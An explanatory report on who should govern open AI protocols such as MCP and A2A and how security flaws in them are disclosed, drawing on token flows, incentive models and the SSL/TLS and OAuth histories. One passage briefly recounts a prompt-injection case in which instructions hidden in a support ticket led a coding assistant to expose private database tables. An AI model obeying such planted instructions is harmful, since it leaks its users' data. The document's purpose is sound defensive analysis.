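# Vendor-neutral governance and coordinated vulnerability disclosure for open AI protocols

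## What is an open AI protocol, and who is exposed when it has a security flaw?

An open AI protocol is a published set of rules by which AI applications exchange requests and data with other companies' software. Anyone may build software that follows the rules. Two widely used examples are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets AI agents find each other and delegate tasks. An agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and takes a series of actions towards a goal. Agents often act inside someone's files, mailbox or customer database, so the software at each end has to handle the credentials that give access to them. Sharing a protocol raises two governance questions: who should control its text when competitors use it, and how people should report, fix and publish a security flaw that affects many companies'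 products at once.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published MCP on 25 November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024), the protocol was meant to solve the problem that every new data source needed its own custom connection. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, call this an N × M problem. Developers may have to write N × M adapters to connect each of N applications to M tools. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one implementation, or N + M in all. For 20 applications and 500 tools, that means 520 implementations instead of 10,000 adapters.

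A2A began at Google and does the same job for connections between agents. Before A2A, developers had to write new integration code for each pair of agents built on different frameworks, according to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026). Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects.

MCP has spread quickly. Its software development kits (SDKs) are libraries that implement the protocol so that other developers don't have to. On 24 November 2026, two of MCP's lead maintainers reported that the SDKs had been downloaded more than 700 million times in 30 days, up from a little over 90 million a month a year earlier (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). More than 4.5 billion of the 5 billion downloads since launch came in the past year. These counts cover the Python, TypeScript,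 C#, Rust and Ruby libraries, and they overstate the number of users because an automated build can download the same library many times a day.

Figures on use are patchier. Calls to Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), which gives no absolute number. In December 2025 the MCP project counted 10,000 active servers (the programs that offer tools and data) and listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that supported the protocol. An unofficial tracker, AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, listed 78,140 servers on 5 December 2026, though a listed server may have no users. Ten packages accounted for about 65% of the installs it could measure. If that is roughly right, a flaw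 in one popular package could matter more than flaws in thousands of obscure ones.

More than 150 organisations backed A2A in August 2026, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft had built support for it into their cloud services. There are no counts of its traffic.

### Hosts, clients, servers and the user

MCP divides the work among three pieces of software, defined in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The *host* is the application a person uses, such as a chat assistant or a code editor. The host creates *clients* inside itself, one for each server it connects to. A *server* offers tools to run, data to read or ready-made prompts. It may be a program on the user's machine or a service on the internet.

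The host is responsible for most of the safety work. It asks the user for consent, decides which connections to allow, and does not share the full conversation with servers. By design, a server should receive only the context it needs and should not be able to see into other servers. The designers wanted servers to be very easy to build, which helps explain why there are so many and why their quality is so uneven.

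For remote connections, MCP bases its access control on OAuth, a framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that publishes many internet standards. OAuth lets a user or company grant software limited access without handing over a password. The software receives an *access token*, a string of characters that represents the permission. MCP uses bearer tokens, which anyone who has them can use. A separate component, the *authorization server*, checks who is asking and issues the tokens. The user whose data is being accessed is the *resource owner*.

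### One request across three companies

Suppose that company A makes a desktop assistant, company B runs an online file store with an MCP server, and company C is a customer of both. An employee of C asks the assistant to fetch a board presentation from the file store. C runs the authorization server as part of its staff sign-in system, and B has agreed to trust it, though B could also run its own. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces a request of this kind under the July 2026 revision of the specification. With these three companies, the request proceeds as follows.

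1. The assistant sends its request to B's server with no token. B's server refuses, and its refusal includes the address of a small file that lists the authorization servers B trusts.
2. The assistant reads that file and then a similar one at C's authorization server, from which it learns where to send the user and which protections the server supports.
3. The assistant identifies itself. A and C's authorization server may never have dealt with each other, so the assistant gives as its name a web address where A has published a description of it. C's server can still turn it away.
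4. The assistant invents a secret and opens the user's browser at C's authorization server, sending along a scrambled version (a hash) of the secret and the name of the one server where it wants to use the token. The employee signs in and approves a narrow permission, say to read one folder. The password never reaches A.
5. C's authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant checks that the code came from the server it expected, then trades the code and the original secret for an access token. It may also get a refresh token, with which it can obtain new access tokens later.
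6. The assistant repeats its request, this time with the access token. B's server checks that the token is meant for B, is still valid and covers the file.
7. If B keeps its files with an outside storage supplier, B's server uses a different credential for that leg of the journey. The specification forbids it to pass on the token that it got from the assistant.
8. The presentation travels back to the assistant.

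If the assistant later tries something the token does not cover, such as deleting the file, B's server refuses and names the missing permission, which the assistant then has to request. Otherwise the user consents only once, at step 4, and the assistant may make hundreds of calls under that consent. Dissanayaka regards this as the main gap OAuth leaves for agents, because a valid token proves that the user granted access but is no evidence that the user wanted a particular action.

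By the end several credentials exist, in different hands:

| Credential | Issuer | Holder | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's password | C | The employee | Potentially everything the employee can reach, and the power to approve other software |
| One-time code | C's authorization server | The browser, then A's assistant | Nothing, without the secret from step 4 |
| Access token | C's authorization server | A's assistant; B's server also sees it on every request | The files the employee approved, until the token expires |
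| Refresh token | C's authorization server | A's assistant | New access tokens, until C's server cancels or replaces it |
| Storage credential | B's storage supplier | B's server | Whatever B's server may read, possibly including other customers' files |

C's data is at risk in almost every row, although the tokens are stored in software that A and B wrote. C may not notice if a token is stolen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that attackers can take tokens from a client's storage or from a server's cache and logs, and that requests made with stolen tokens look legitimate. Making tokens short-lived and tying each one to a single destination limit the damage, but neither measure helps C detect the theft.

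Some MCP connections lack even these protections. Authorization is optional, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), and the flow above applies only to connections over the web. A server on the user's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, the settings it starts with. The exposure there is wider than one folder because, according to the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client, so an attacker who controls one may be able to do anything on that machine that the assistant could.

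A2A adds further links by connecting a user, a *client agent* that acts for the user, and a *remote agent* that does the work. The remote agent publishes a file called an *Agent Card*. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that this file lists the agent's skills, how to reach it and what security it requires. The client agent then sends the remote agent a task. According to A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, the client agent must obtain any credentials outside the protocol and attach them to its messages.

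Suppose the assistant hands the job to an agent at B, and that agent hands part of it to another at a fourth company. If the last agent needs more authority, it can pause its task, and each agent before it can pause in turn until the question reaches a person. But AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. The agents' makers, the issuer of the credential or an extension to the protocol must settle that. Remote agents also do not have to reveal their plans, tools or prompts. Xiong and colleagues note that this appeals to companies that want to keep their methods private, but makes it harder to find faults and to decide who is liable for them.

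### Three places where a flaw can sit

A flaw may lie in the specification, in a shared SDK or in a single deployment, and its place determines who can repair it.

A **specification flaw** remains even when all software follows the rules correctly. Step 5 above includes a repair for one. An assistant may deal with many authorization servers, one of which may be run by an attacker. In a "mix-up" attack, the attacker gets the assistant to send it a code or token that an honest server issued. The assistant can defend against this by checking the issuer's name on each response. Until July 2026 the specification only encouraged this check, Dissanayaka notes, so an assistant could meet every requirement and still be vulnerable. Assistants must now check the name whenever a response includes it. Authorization servers, however, are only advised to include it, and if a server neither includes the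 name nor advertises that it will, the assistant proceeds without the check. The Model Context Protocol maintainers expect to require servers to include the name in a later revision of the specification.

Only the protocol's *steward*, the body responsible for its text and the rules for changing it, can make a repair like that. The new text protects nobody until the makers of clients and authorization servers change their products. The maintainers are introducing the change in stages, presumably because a strict rule from the start would have cut off every authorization server that did not yet comply.

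A change to the specification can also shift a risk onto someone else. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions, which let a server recognise a returning client by an identifier. Older guidance had warned that an attacker who stole a session identifier could impersonate the client if the server required no other proof. Servers that need to remember something between calls now issue their own "handles", such as a shopping basket number. A commentary from the Agentic AI Foundation cautions that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk to the developers of individual tools.

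Flaws in an **SDK** are implementation flaws, meaning weaknesses in one piece of software that its maintainer can repair. They spread to products that include the SDK. For example, the specification requires clients to compare the issuer's name exactly, without first normalizing capital letters or trailing slashes. If an SDK normalized them anyway, the specification would still be sound and a company that had written its own client from scratch would be safe, but every client that relied on the SDK for this check would have the flaw. The SDK's maintainers might fix it in an afternoon, but each vendor would then have to adopt, test and ship the new version, and some users would have to install an update.

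The same gap between releasing a fix and installing it also affects finished products built with MCP. A flaw in the MCP functions of AI Engine, an add-on for the website software WordPress, let attackers raise their own privileges. It affected more than 100,000 sites, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026). A patch came out on 18 June 2025, but it protected a site only once it was installed there.

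The third place is a single **deployment**, one company's running service. In May 2025, a flaw at Asana, which makes work management software, let data cross between customers. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says up to 1,000 enterprises were affected. Asana could repair its own service without waiting for a new specification or another vendor, so even a flaw that affects many customers may need only one party to fix it.

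The coalition's catalogue lists 7 threats specific to MCP's design, 8 known threats that take a different form in MCP, and 19 conventional security problems. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from ordinary implementation work, though the number of threats in each category is weak evidence of how often they occur or how much harm they do.

Some weaknesses are hard to trace to any one part of a system. Many companies run a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server as a go-between for an older service, and the go-between may use one fixed identity there on behalf of all its clients. Once a user has approved that identity, the older service may set a cookie in the user's browser and skip the consent screen next time. An attacker can then register a new client with the go-between and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, no consent screen appears and the attacker gets the access. Security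 engineers call this a "confused deputy". The cookie, the fixed identity and the open registration are all normal conveniences. Under MCP guidance, the operator of the go-between must fix the problem by asking for the user's consent separately for each client.

Responsibility is less obvious in another of the coalition's examples. Researchers put instructions for an AI model into a support ticket. A coding assistant read the ticket and exposed private tables from a database at Supabase, a database company, through an MCP server with direct access to the database. Supabase could narrow that access, the assistant's maker could have it ask for approval more often, and a model's developer could train it to resist such instructions. When several parties could act, each may think that another should, or that there is no flaw, as happened in a 2026 dispute over how MCP starts programs on a user's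 machine.

### The terms of disclosure

Anyone who knows of a flaw can exploit it until the last affected system is repaired. The usual response is *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), in which the finder reports the flaw privately to those who can fix it and agrees with them on when to publish. The agreed period of silence is the *embargo*. A published flaw normally has a *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a public label that lets people confirm they are discussing the same vulnerability. The WordPress flaw, for example, is CVE-2025-5071. A *CVE Numbering Authority* (CNA) is an organisation authorised to assign these identifiers within a stated scope, such as its own products.

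For a flaw in one company's service, the embargo may need to include only the finder and that company. For a flaw in an SDK, the maintainers have to decide whether to warn the largest vendors before releasing a fix that attackers can also read. A flaw in the specification may require fixes from every company that makes a client, server or authorization server, and each company the finder tells increases the risk of a leak before those fixes are ready.

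## Why might a protocol that carries many parties' credentials need a neutral steward?

When someone finds a flaw in a specification, the steward has to receive the report, judge it, decide whom to warn, and revise the text. If the steward is a company that sells products built on the protocol, it has a commercial interest in how each of these jobs is done. A *vendor-neutral* steward works under rules that stop any company from deciding alone how the protocol changes.

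Anthropic was MCP's corporate steward for its first year. David Soria Parra, one of the protocol's creators, told OpenUK that the team knew early on that a true standard had to stay vendor-neutral and free of trademark and licence risks. Those reasons are mainly commercial. The security case for neutrality is based on incentives and holds even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Fixes that are worth making but don't get made

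In the file-store example, most of the data at risk belonged to company C, which had written neither the assistant nor the server. A company that controls a protocol suffers part of the harm from a flaw, through its own customers and its reputation, while other companies and their customers suffer the rest. But much of the burden of fixing the flaw may fall on the controlling company, especially if the fix is a *breaking* change, which stops software written to the old rules from working. The company has to change its own products, help outside developers change theirs, and take the blame for whatever fails during the transition.

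A small model makes the problem precise. Let *H* be the total harm that a flaw will do if nobody repairs it, *s* the share of that harm that the controller bears, and *C* the controller's own cost of repair. A controller that considers only its own losses makes the repair when

*sH* > *C*.

Other companies have to spend money on the change too. If *T* is the total cost, including *C*, the repair is worthwhile for everyone taken together when

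*H* > *T*.

The two tests always agree only if the controller's share of the harm, *s*, equals its share of the cost, *C*/*T*. If its share of the harm is smaller, some worthwhile repairs don't happen. For example, suppose a flaw would do harm of 100, of which the controller bears 20%, and the repair costs 75, of which the controller pays 30. The repair would leave everyone together 25 better off, but the controller compares 20 with 30 and leaves the flaw alone. At these costs and this share of the harm, it would act only if the harm exceeded 150, so flaws with harm between 75 and 150 stay in the specification.

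A controller can also order repairs that cost more than they save. If it bears 60% of the harm but pays only 15 of the repair's total cost of 75, it will order the repair whenever the harm exceeds 25. When the harm is between 25 and 75, the repair isn't worth its cost, but the other companies still have to pay the remaining 60.

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled how a vendor of ordinary software chooses when to release a patch. In their model, the vendor typically releases it later than would be best for society.

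Economists reply to this sort of reasoning that a platform's owner profits when others build good things for it, so it has some reason to care about their losses, and *s* may be larger than it looks. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) discuss this idea and its exceptions in *Four Paths to Compatibility*. An owner may restrict outsiders inefficiently if, for example, it has a large installed base or if independent add-ons would strengthen a competing platform. The last exception seems to fit MCP well. A server built for Claude can also work with ChatGPT and Gemini, so Anthropic could never have captured the whole benefit of a safe and plentiful supply of servers.

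### Knowing first, and judging one's own design

Vulnerability reports reach the steward first. A steward with its own products can start patching them that day, while its rivals wait to be told. It may also learn which rivals' products are vulnerable, since a good report often names the products in which an attack works. Even a scrupulous company would have trouble proving that its product teams hadn't seen the report early.

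The steward must also decide whether the reported behaviour is a flaw. If its own engineers designed that behaviour, calling it a flaw means admitting a mistake and taking on the repair. It is much easier to call the behaviour a feature or leave other developers to handle it.

Outsiders find it hard to judge the motives behind such decisions, as they did when Google redesigned Chrome's extension system. In 2019 Google announced that it would replace an interface that let extensions inspect and cancel network requests as they happened. Under the new one, extensions declare their blocking rules in advance, and Chrome limits how many can be active. Google gave security and performance as its reasons. The old interface did pose a security risk, because it gave broad powers to all extensions, including malicious ones. But Google sells advertising, and the change also restricted ad blockers, though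 developers dispute by how much. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) describes the redesign as a political choice made in technical form.

When the company that writes a protocol's rules also profits from them, users can't easily tell a security fix from a commercial move, and they may resist a fix they ought to accept. A neutral steward should find it easier to get a painful change adopted, because fewer people will suspect its motives.

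### Why rivals might hold back

The MCP specification has an open licence, so a rival doesn't need permission to use it. Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, call this freedom *access rights* and distinguish it from *control rights*, the power to decide later how a technology changes. A company with full access may still hesitate to invest if a competitor holds the control rights. The competitor could wait until the company had spent the money and then change the technology to suit itself, which economists call *hold-up*.

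Some companies have more to fear from hold-up than others. An application developer who relies on a library's common interface can carry on after a quarrel with the owner, who is unlikely to break that interface for everyone, but a chip maker needs the library to keep supporting its particular chips. When Meta handed the machine-learning library PyTorch to a foundation, Yue and Nagle found, as they expected, that chip makers took a larger part in the project while other outside companies did not. The nearest equivalents for MCP are probably the sellers of sign-in systems and security gateways, whose products must closely fit the protocol's authorization rules. A steward would also want these companies' help with a security flaw.

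A mild form of the same problem arose in messaging. Matrix, a project that connects separate messaging systems, adopted an encryption algorithm from the messenger Signal, partly to improve its chances of one day connecting with Signal and other apps that used it. Matrix could use the algorithm but had no say over Signal's network, and Signal's project lead, Moxie Marlinspike, declined to connect the two, according to Matrix's essay *On privacy versus freedom* (2020).

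A distrustful rival could also *fork* the protocol, which means copying it and developing a separate version. The threat of a fork may restrain a controller, but an actual fork would destroy much of the value of having a common protocol. If every application and tool had to support two incompatible versions, developers would need twice as many implementations. Two groups already in conflict would each have to fix any flaw in the text that both versions inherited.

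Companies gave reasons of this kind when they joined the AAIF. In the launch announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), Swami Sivasubramanian of Amazon Web Services said that a neutral home ensures developers can "invest confidently" in MCP. Dane Knecht of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, said that open standards let people build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in". Launch-day quotations are weak evidence, though, and both companies had built support for MCP while Anthropic still controlled it, so single control evidently didn't prevent adoption. It may have limited how much rivals were willing to commit to the protocol, but the quotations aren't enough to tell.

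### A neutral vote can fail too

Taking control away from one company doesn't ensure that the right fixes get made. Suppose, as another illustration, that five companies govern a protocol by majority vote and share the cost of any fix equally.

| Member | Harm avoided | Cost of the fix | Net gain | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most exposed company | 60 | 15 | +45 | For |
| Each of the other four | 10 | 15 | −5 | Against |
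| All five together | 100 | 75 | +25 | Fails, four to one |

The most exposed company would have made the fix if it had controlled the protocol alone, but any of the other four would have refused. Neutral governance therefore does worse than single ownership when the owner is the most exposed company.

*Cooperatives vs. Outside Ownership* (Hart and Moore, 1998) compares a cooperative, in which each member has one vote, with a firm under an outside owner. The cooperative can choose badly because the median voter may not want what is best for the members on average. In the example here, the median member loses 5 from the fix, while members gain 5 on average. An outside owner can also choose badly, by suiting the marginal customer, the one about to leave, at the expense of the average one. If all the members rank the options in the same order, they vote unanimously for the best. *The Governance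 of Exchanges* (1996) adds that cooperatives become relatively less efficient as their members' interests grow more skewed. Neither work is about protocols, but a protocol that serves code editors, banks and cloud providers seems likely to have members with very uneven exposure to any one flaw.

The companies could make a deal to get the fix made. The exposed company could pay each of the others 6 and still come out 21 ahead. Or the five could divide the 75 in proportion to the harm each would avoid. The exposed company would then pay 45 and the others 7.50 each, and all five would gain.

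Such deals are harder to reach than one would expect from the arithmetic. Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, modelled a committee whose members each back their own design and can offer concessions to win the others over. Some delay is useful in this model because the designs improve with time. Delay becomes excessive when members both have a private stake in which design wins and lose more by making a concession than the receiver gains. Standards bodies often restrict bargaining, especially over money, partly because they fear breaching competition law. Security adds another obstacle, since a company that asks for help with the cost has to tell its competitors how exposed it is.

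The vote works even less well when the harm falls on people who have no vote. Suppose the total harm is still 100, but each of the five members suffers 10 and customers outside the foundation suffer the other 50. Each member still loses 15 by adopting the fix but now avoids only 10 of harm, so all five vote against it. Company C in the file-store example could easily be one of those customers. A foundation can therefore be neutral between vendors and still neglect everyone else. Gamba and colleagues object to the AAIF on these grounds, because it gives user organisations no formal standing. They contrast it with the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the architecture of internet protocols and directs that protocol decisions favour end users when interests conflict.

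### The case for one owner

The most obvious advantage of a single owner is speed. Marlinspike (writing as moxie0, 2016) argued in *Reflections* that a protocol becomes very difficult to change once independent parties run their own software for it. Email still lacked end-to-end encryption, which keeps a message secret even from the companies that carry it, while WhatsApp had brought it to more than a billion users with a single software update. Marlinspike also thought that open-source software gave users of a centralised service enough protection, since they could set up an alternative if the owner behaved badly.

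*An Objection to 'The ecosystem is moving'* replies that Marlinspike chose the examples carefully. Marlinspike described HTTP, the Web's basic protocol, as stuck in time, but few people conclude that everyone should give up on the Web.

WhatsApp could act so fast because it controlled both the app on every user's phone and the service behind it. Nobody controls all of MCP's clients and servers. When Anthropic was the steward, it could rewrite the specification on its own, but it couldn't update Google's assistant or a bank's server. Having one company control the specification saves time in drafting changes, but perhaps very little after that.

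The drafting stage can still be long. Simcoe measured the effect of commercial conflict at the IETF between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was becoming a business. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation in a committee was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Participation grew by 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies about eight additional months for a typical standard. As a baseline, Simcoe used documents that go through the same publication process but don't become standards, so members have less to fight over. The study covered new standards, and a committee may move faster under an immediate threat of attack, but it may not if members disagree about whose products have to change.

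Farrell and Simcoe note that committees can avoid deadlock by starting early, before companies have committed to rival designs. Xiong and colleagues think the early move to a neutral institution matters more than the number of companies that joined the AAIF. Gamba and colleagues are more critical of the move because companies settled the protocol's institutions before any period of community governance. In ad blocking, by contrast, volunteers had run the main shared list of blocking rules for five years before a comparable commercial arrangement appeared. An early start probably makes agreement among vendors easier, but it leaves outsiders less time to organise.

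A single owner also has expertise, since the people who designed a protocol usually understand it best, but they can stay involved after a transfer. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic said that the project's governance model would "remain unchanged" when it gave MCP to the AAIF. The project's own announcement, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), presented the move as a way to ensure vendor-neutrality and long-term independence. Both can be true, but with this continuity, the people who judge vulnerability reports may still be the protocol's designers, working for the same employers as before.

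The founder also chooses the protocol's new home. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* describes a technology's sponsor choosing among certifiers, some more sympathetic to sponsors and others more concerned with quality for users. As Farrell and Simcoe summarise the result, sponsors go to the friendliest body whose approval will still persuade people to adopt the technology. This doesn't mean that Anthropic reasoned this way, but it does make a donation alone weak evidence of independence.

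Defenders of single ownership are largely right about accountability. Customers know which company to complain to and a regulator knows which one to fine, whereas each member of a foundation can blame the others. This advantage is limited, though, because a company answers to its own customers and shareholders, which does little for people who use a rival's product.

The other serious objection to a neutral steward is that it may reduce funding for security. A company that controls a protocol has a good reason to pay people to secure it, but Yue and Nagle warn that giving up control weakens that reason because the company then has less at stake. Meta did contribute less to PyTorch after the handover. Other companies may not fill the gap, since each of them benefits from a safer protocol no matter who pays. A foundation can use membership fees to employ security staff, but their budget shouldn't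 depend on the goodwill of a company whose design they may have to criticise.

### Which safeguard answers which problem

Each of these problems calls for its own remedy, and a neutral owner could lack all of them.

| Problem | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An owner or a majority refuses a worthwhile fix | A security team with its own mandate to change the specification | It can't make companies adopt the change |
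| Some companies pay more than they gain | A common fund for the cost of breaking changes | Members must agree on it before they know who will need it |
| One company learns of flaws first | Equal early notice for all who must prepare fixes | More people who might leak |
| Designers judge complaints about their own design | Recusal | The most expert people lose their vote |
| The steward delays | A publication date that an outsider sets | Slow vendors may not be ready |
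| The harm falls on non-members | A right for users to challenge decisions | Slower decisions, and disputes over who speaks for users |

Recusal would not work in the five-company example, because every member has money at stake and nobody would be left to vote. It suits the narrower question of whether a reported behaviour is a flaw, when only one company's engineers designed that behaviour. Those engineers can still explain the design to the people who decide.

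The five companies need a security team that can compare 100 with 75 and order the change without a vote. Research on the economics of standards offers some support for this. Farrell and Simcoe report that some standards bodies let one party break deadlocks. In one of their own models, a powerful decision-maker who first gathers information from a committee often does better than either a committee without one or a quick, uninformed choice. But standards bodies typically can't enforce their decisions, and the four reluctant companies could ignore the new text, which is why the common fund matters. The team may also order too many fixes, because it will take the blame for an attack and pays none of the cost of a breaking change. Members should be able to appeal, as long as an appeal doesn't suspend an urgent repair.

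Early notice of a vulnerability can leak, so it has to be limited to companies that must write a fix. Those companies should all be told at the same time, including the protocol's founder, regardless of the membership fees they pay. Members of the team handling the vulnerability report whose employers sell affected products would have to keep it from their colleagues. Rival companies can't observe whether they do, but the team could record who received what and when, and publish the record once the fix is out.

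An outside deadline is better supported by evidence than the other safeguards. In the model by Arora and colleagues, an authority acting in the public interest does best to shorten the period of secrecy so that the vendor works faster, and a longer period doesn't always produce a better patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* used data from CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability reports, and the security site SecurityFocus, and its results suggest that disclosure speeds up patches. In the incentive model, a publication date raises *s* because customers will learn that the company had a warning and did nothing. But both works concern vendors that patch their own products. When a dozen companies have to change together, they all face the same date, and it leaves the slowest company's customers exposed.

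## What changed when earlier technologies left one company's control?

Netscape's web encryption, the OAuth framework, Google's SPDY web protocol and Meta's machine-learning library PyTorch all moved from their founders to a more neutral body. Each was already popular, and its founders chose when to hand it over, so these were not controlled experiments. But the records are good enough to show how much changed under the new steward, and whether the technology became safer or just attracted more companies.

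### How SSL became TLS

Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) encrypted the traffic between a browser and a website. Netscape, which made the leading browser of the mid-1990s, designed SSL and shipped it without waiting for a standards body. Netscape's Taher Elgamal presented it to the IETF in April 1995, in slides titled *The Secure Sockets Layer Protocol (SSL)*.

That July, Elgamal chaired an IETF session on forming a working group, with a mailing list to be run from netscape.com. According to the minutes, *Secure Socket Layer BOF (SSL)* (Fernandez, 1995), when someone pointed out that SSL wasn't a standard, Elgamal asked what "standard" meant, since a million copies were in use. Another attendee asked whether Netscape would accept the group's engineering or ignore it. Attendees still agreed to form a group, because otherwise Netscape could go ahead with its own protocol plans, and the result might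 dominate the market.

Microsoft had built a rival to SSL called PCT. It overcame some of the shortcomings of SSL 2.0, according to O'Reilly's *Appendix C. The SSL 3.0 Protocol*, and Netscape adopted its advances in SSL 3.0. Some of the improvement in security therefore came from competition, before any neutral steward was involved, but that competition also threatened to fork the protocol.

In March 1996 Microsoft and Netscape committed to a single protocol. The next month Microsoft circulated a draft that added features from PCT to SSL 3.0. Its covering letter, *Merged Transport Layer Protocol Development* (1996), lists support for datagrams (packets that may get lost or arrive out of order), for data that a server encrypts in advance, and for authentication with a shared secret. Elgamal (1996) replied that the proposed changes were insecure, off the subject or irrelevant, and that the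 group should start from SSL 3.0 unchanged. Microsoft presumably didn't want to depend on a text that its main rival controlled, while Netscape had an obvious interest in a standard close to the software it had already shipped.

Other companies disliked being left out. An engineer at Tandem Computers complained of "sub rosa" dealings. Tom Stephens of Microsoft answered that the aim was to settle the two companies' differences quickly so the normal IETF process could go ahead (Stephens, 1996). Twenty-seven people, eight from Netscape and three from Microsoft, met in Palo Alto on 29 May to choose features. According to the minutes (Stephens, 1996), they dropped datagram support, kept better error reporting and couldn't agree about passwords.

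The working group first met officially on 24 June 1996. Its chair, Treese (1996), recorded in *Transport Layer Security Working Group Meeting at the 36th IETF* that it adopted SSL 3.0 as its starting point. But Kemp (1996), in *IETF mtg discussion comments*, recalled that there seemed to be a consensus for SSL 3.0 and that nobody definitively settled the question. Kemp also noted that Paul Kocher, one of SSL 3.0's designers, apologised because much of the work had recently taken place by private email and voicemail, so the move to an open body didn't immediately make the process open.

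The group had planned to submit its standard in December 1996. About 300 people came to its meeting that month, and 30 to 40 of them said they had read the documents. Several objected to a short list of changes to SSL 3.0. Jeff Schiller, the IETF's area director for security, warned that the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, could disband a group that made no progress. The objectors then gave way, and the group agreed unanimously to go ahead (Thayer and Zamick 1996, *TLS WG Minutes*). Schiller's warning was a mild form of the power to break deadlocks that Farrell and Simcoe describe.

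The IESG approved the protocol, by then renamed Transport Layer Security (TLS), on 24 November 1997, after a second ballot. The RFC Editor's *RFC 2246 on The TLS Protocol Version 1.0* (1999) announced its publication on 27 January 1999, 42 months after engineers had agreed to form a group.

For all that effort, the design changed little. The differences from SSL 3.0 are "not dramatic", according to Dierks and Allen (1999), in *The TLS Protocol Version 1.0*, though they are large enough that the two protocols can't talk to each other directly. Two of the changes strengthened the cryptography:

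- Each chunk of data carries a code, computed from the data and a shared secret, that exposes tampering. SSL 3.0 had its own way of computing the code. TLS switched to HMAC, a published construction that the IETF was also adopting elsewhere.
- Both sides derive their encryption keys from a shared secret. TLS splits that secret in half, processes one half with the hash function MD5 and the other with SHA-1, and combines the results. The intention was that the keys would stay safe even if one of the two functions turned out to be weak.

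The group also removed Fortezza, an encryption technology, because it was proprietary and unpublished. The IESG wanted every implementation to support at least one non-proprietary set of algorithms, and its *Protocol Action* (1997) shows that the authors revised the text before the second ballot to require this. The negotiators also changed some details and the name, partly for the sake of appearances, because many people at the June meeting didn't want the IETF to rubber-stamp a vendor's proposal.

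The open group also rejected a risky Microsoft proposal to encrypt data in advance. This would have made servers faster, but Kemp objected that it required a weaker tamper check even in connections that didn't use it. In a poll, two people favoured the proposal and a majority strongly opposed it. The rejection is only weak evidence for the benefits of neutral governance, since Netscape had already rejected Microsoft's additions and was unlikely to have put this one into SSL on its own.

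The maintenance record after the transfer is worse. Fox (2002), in *Internet TAO*, argued that Netscape lost its economic incentive to develop SSL once it became an IETF standard, and that the specification had in effect been frozen since 1996. Barbara Fox worked for Microsoft and had taken part in the Palo Alto meeting, so she wasn't a disinterested observer. Netscape was also losing the browser market, and AOL bought it in 1999, which would have cut its investment no matter who controlled the protocol. Still, there was a long gap before TLS 1.1 appeared in April 2006.

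TLS 1.0 inherited from SSL 3.0 a method of chaining encrypted blocks that let an attacker know one of the inputs to the next encryption in advance. Cryptographers had described the danger by 2002, and the protocol's steward removed it about four years later in TLS 1.1. But most browsers and websites were still using TLS 1.0 five years after that, in September 2011, when two researchers demonstrated a practical attack called BEAST.

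The transfer helped security most clearly by ending the split between SSL and PCT, which let cryptographers concentrate on one protocol. It also brought modest technical improvements. It didn't produce a steward that fixed flaws quickly, and no steward could have updated everyone's browsers and servers.

### OAuth and the editor who quit

OAuth never had a single owner. A small group of web developers, some of them from Twitter and Google, finalized version 1.0 in October 2007. They revised it in June 2009 after someone found a flaw, so an informal group could evidently repair a specification by itself. The IETF had already chartered an OAuth working group in May 2009. It published version 1.0 as RFC 5849 in April 2010, but as an informational document, not a standard. The working group's main product was OAuth 2.0.

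Eran Hammer, who had helped create OAuth 1.0, edited the OAuth 2.0 specification for three years. Hammer resigned in June 2012 and made the reasons public on 26 July. Hammer (2012) wrote that there was no single cause, calling it "a case of death by a thousand cuts". Hammer considered OAuth 2.0 more complex, less interoperable and, above all, less secure than version 1.0. The Register's *OAuth 2.0 standard editor quits, takes name off spec* (2012) quoted Hammer calling it "a bad protocol".

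The main security complaint was about signatures. Under OAuth 1.0, software normally signed each request with a secret that it didn't send, so a thief who copied the token from a request couldn't use it. Version 2.0 dropped the signatures and relied on TLS to hide the token, according to extracts from Hammer's post that Carvalho (2012) forwarded to a mailing list. The result was the bearer token that MCP uses today. TLS protects a token crossing the network, but not if someone steals it from a log or a badly written application.

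The group made its choice because checking a signature requires both sides to assemble exactly the same text from a request, and developers often got this wrong. A simpler protocol may be safer in practice if people implement it correctly. A message on the IETF's discussion list, *Oauth blog post* (2012), attributed the resignation to a disagreement over certain design decisions. Bilbie, an outsider who was writing a library for the new version, sided with Hammer on some points in *OAuth 2.0 and the road to Hell* (2012), including the need to bring signatures back.

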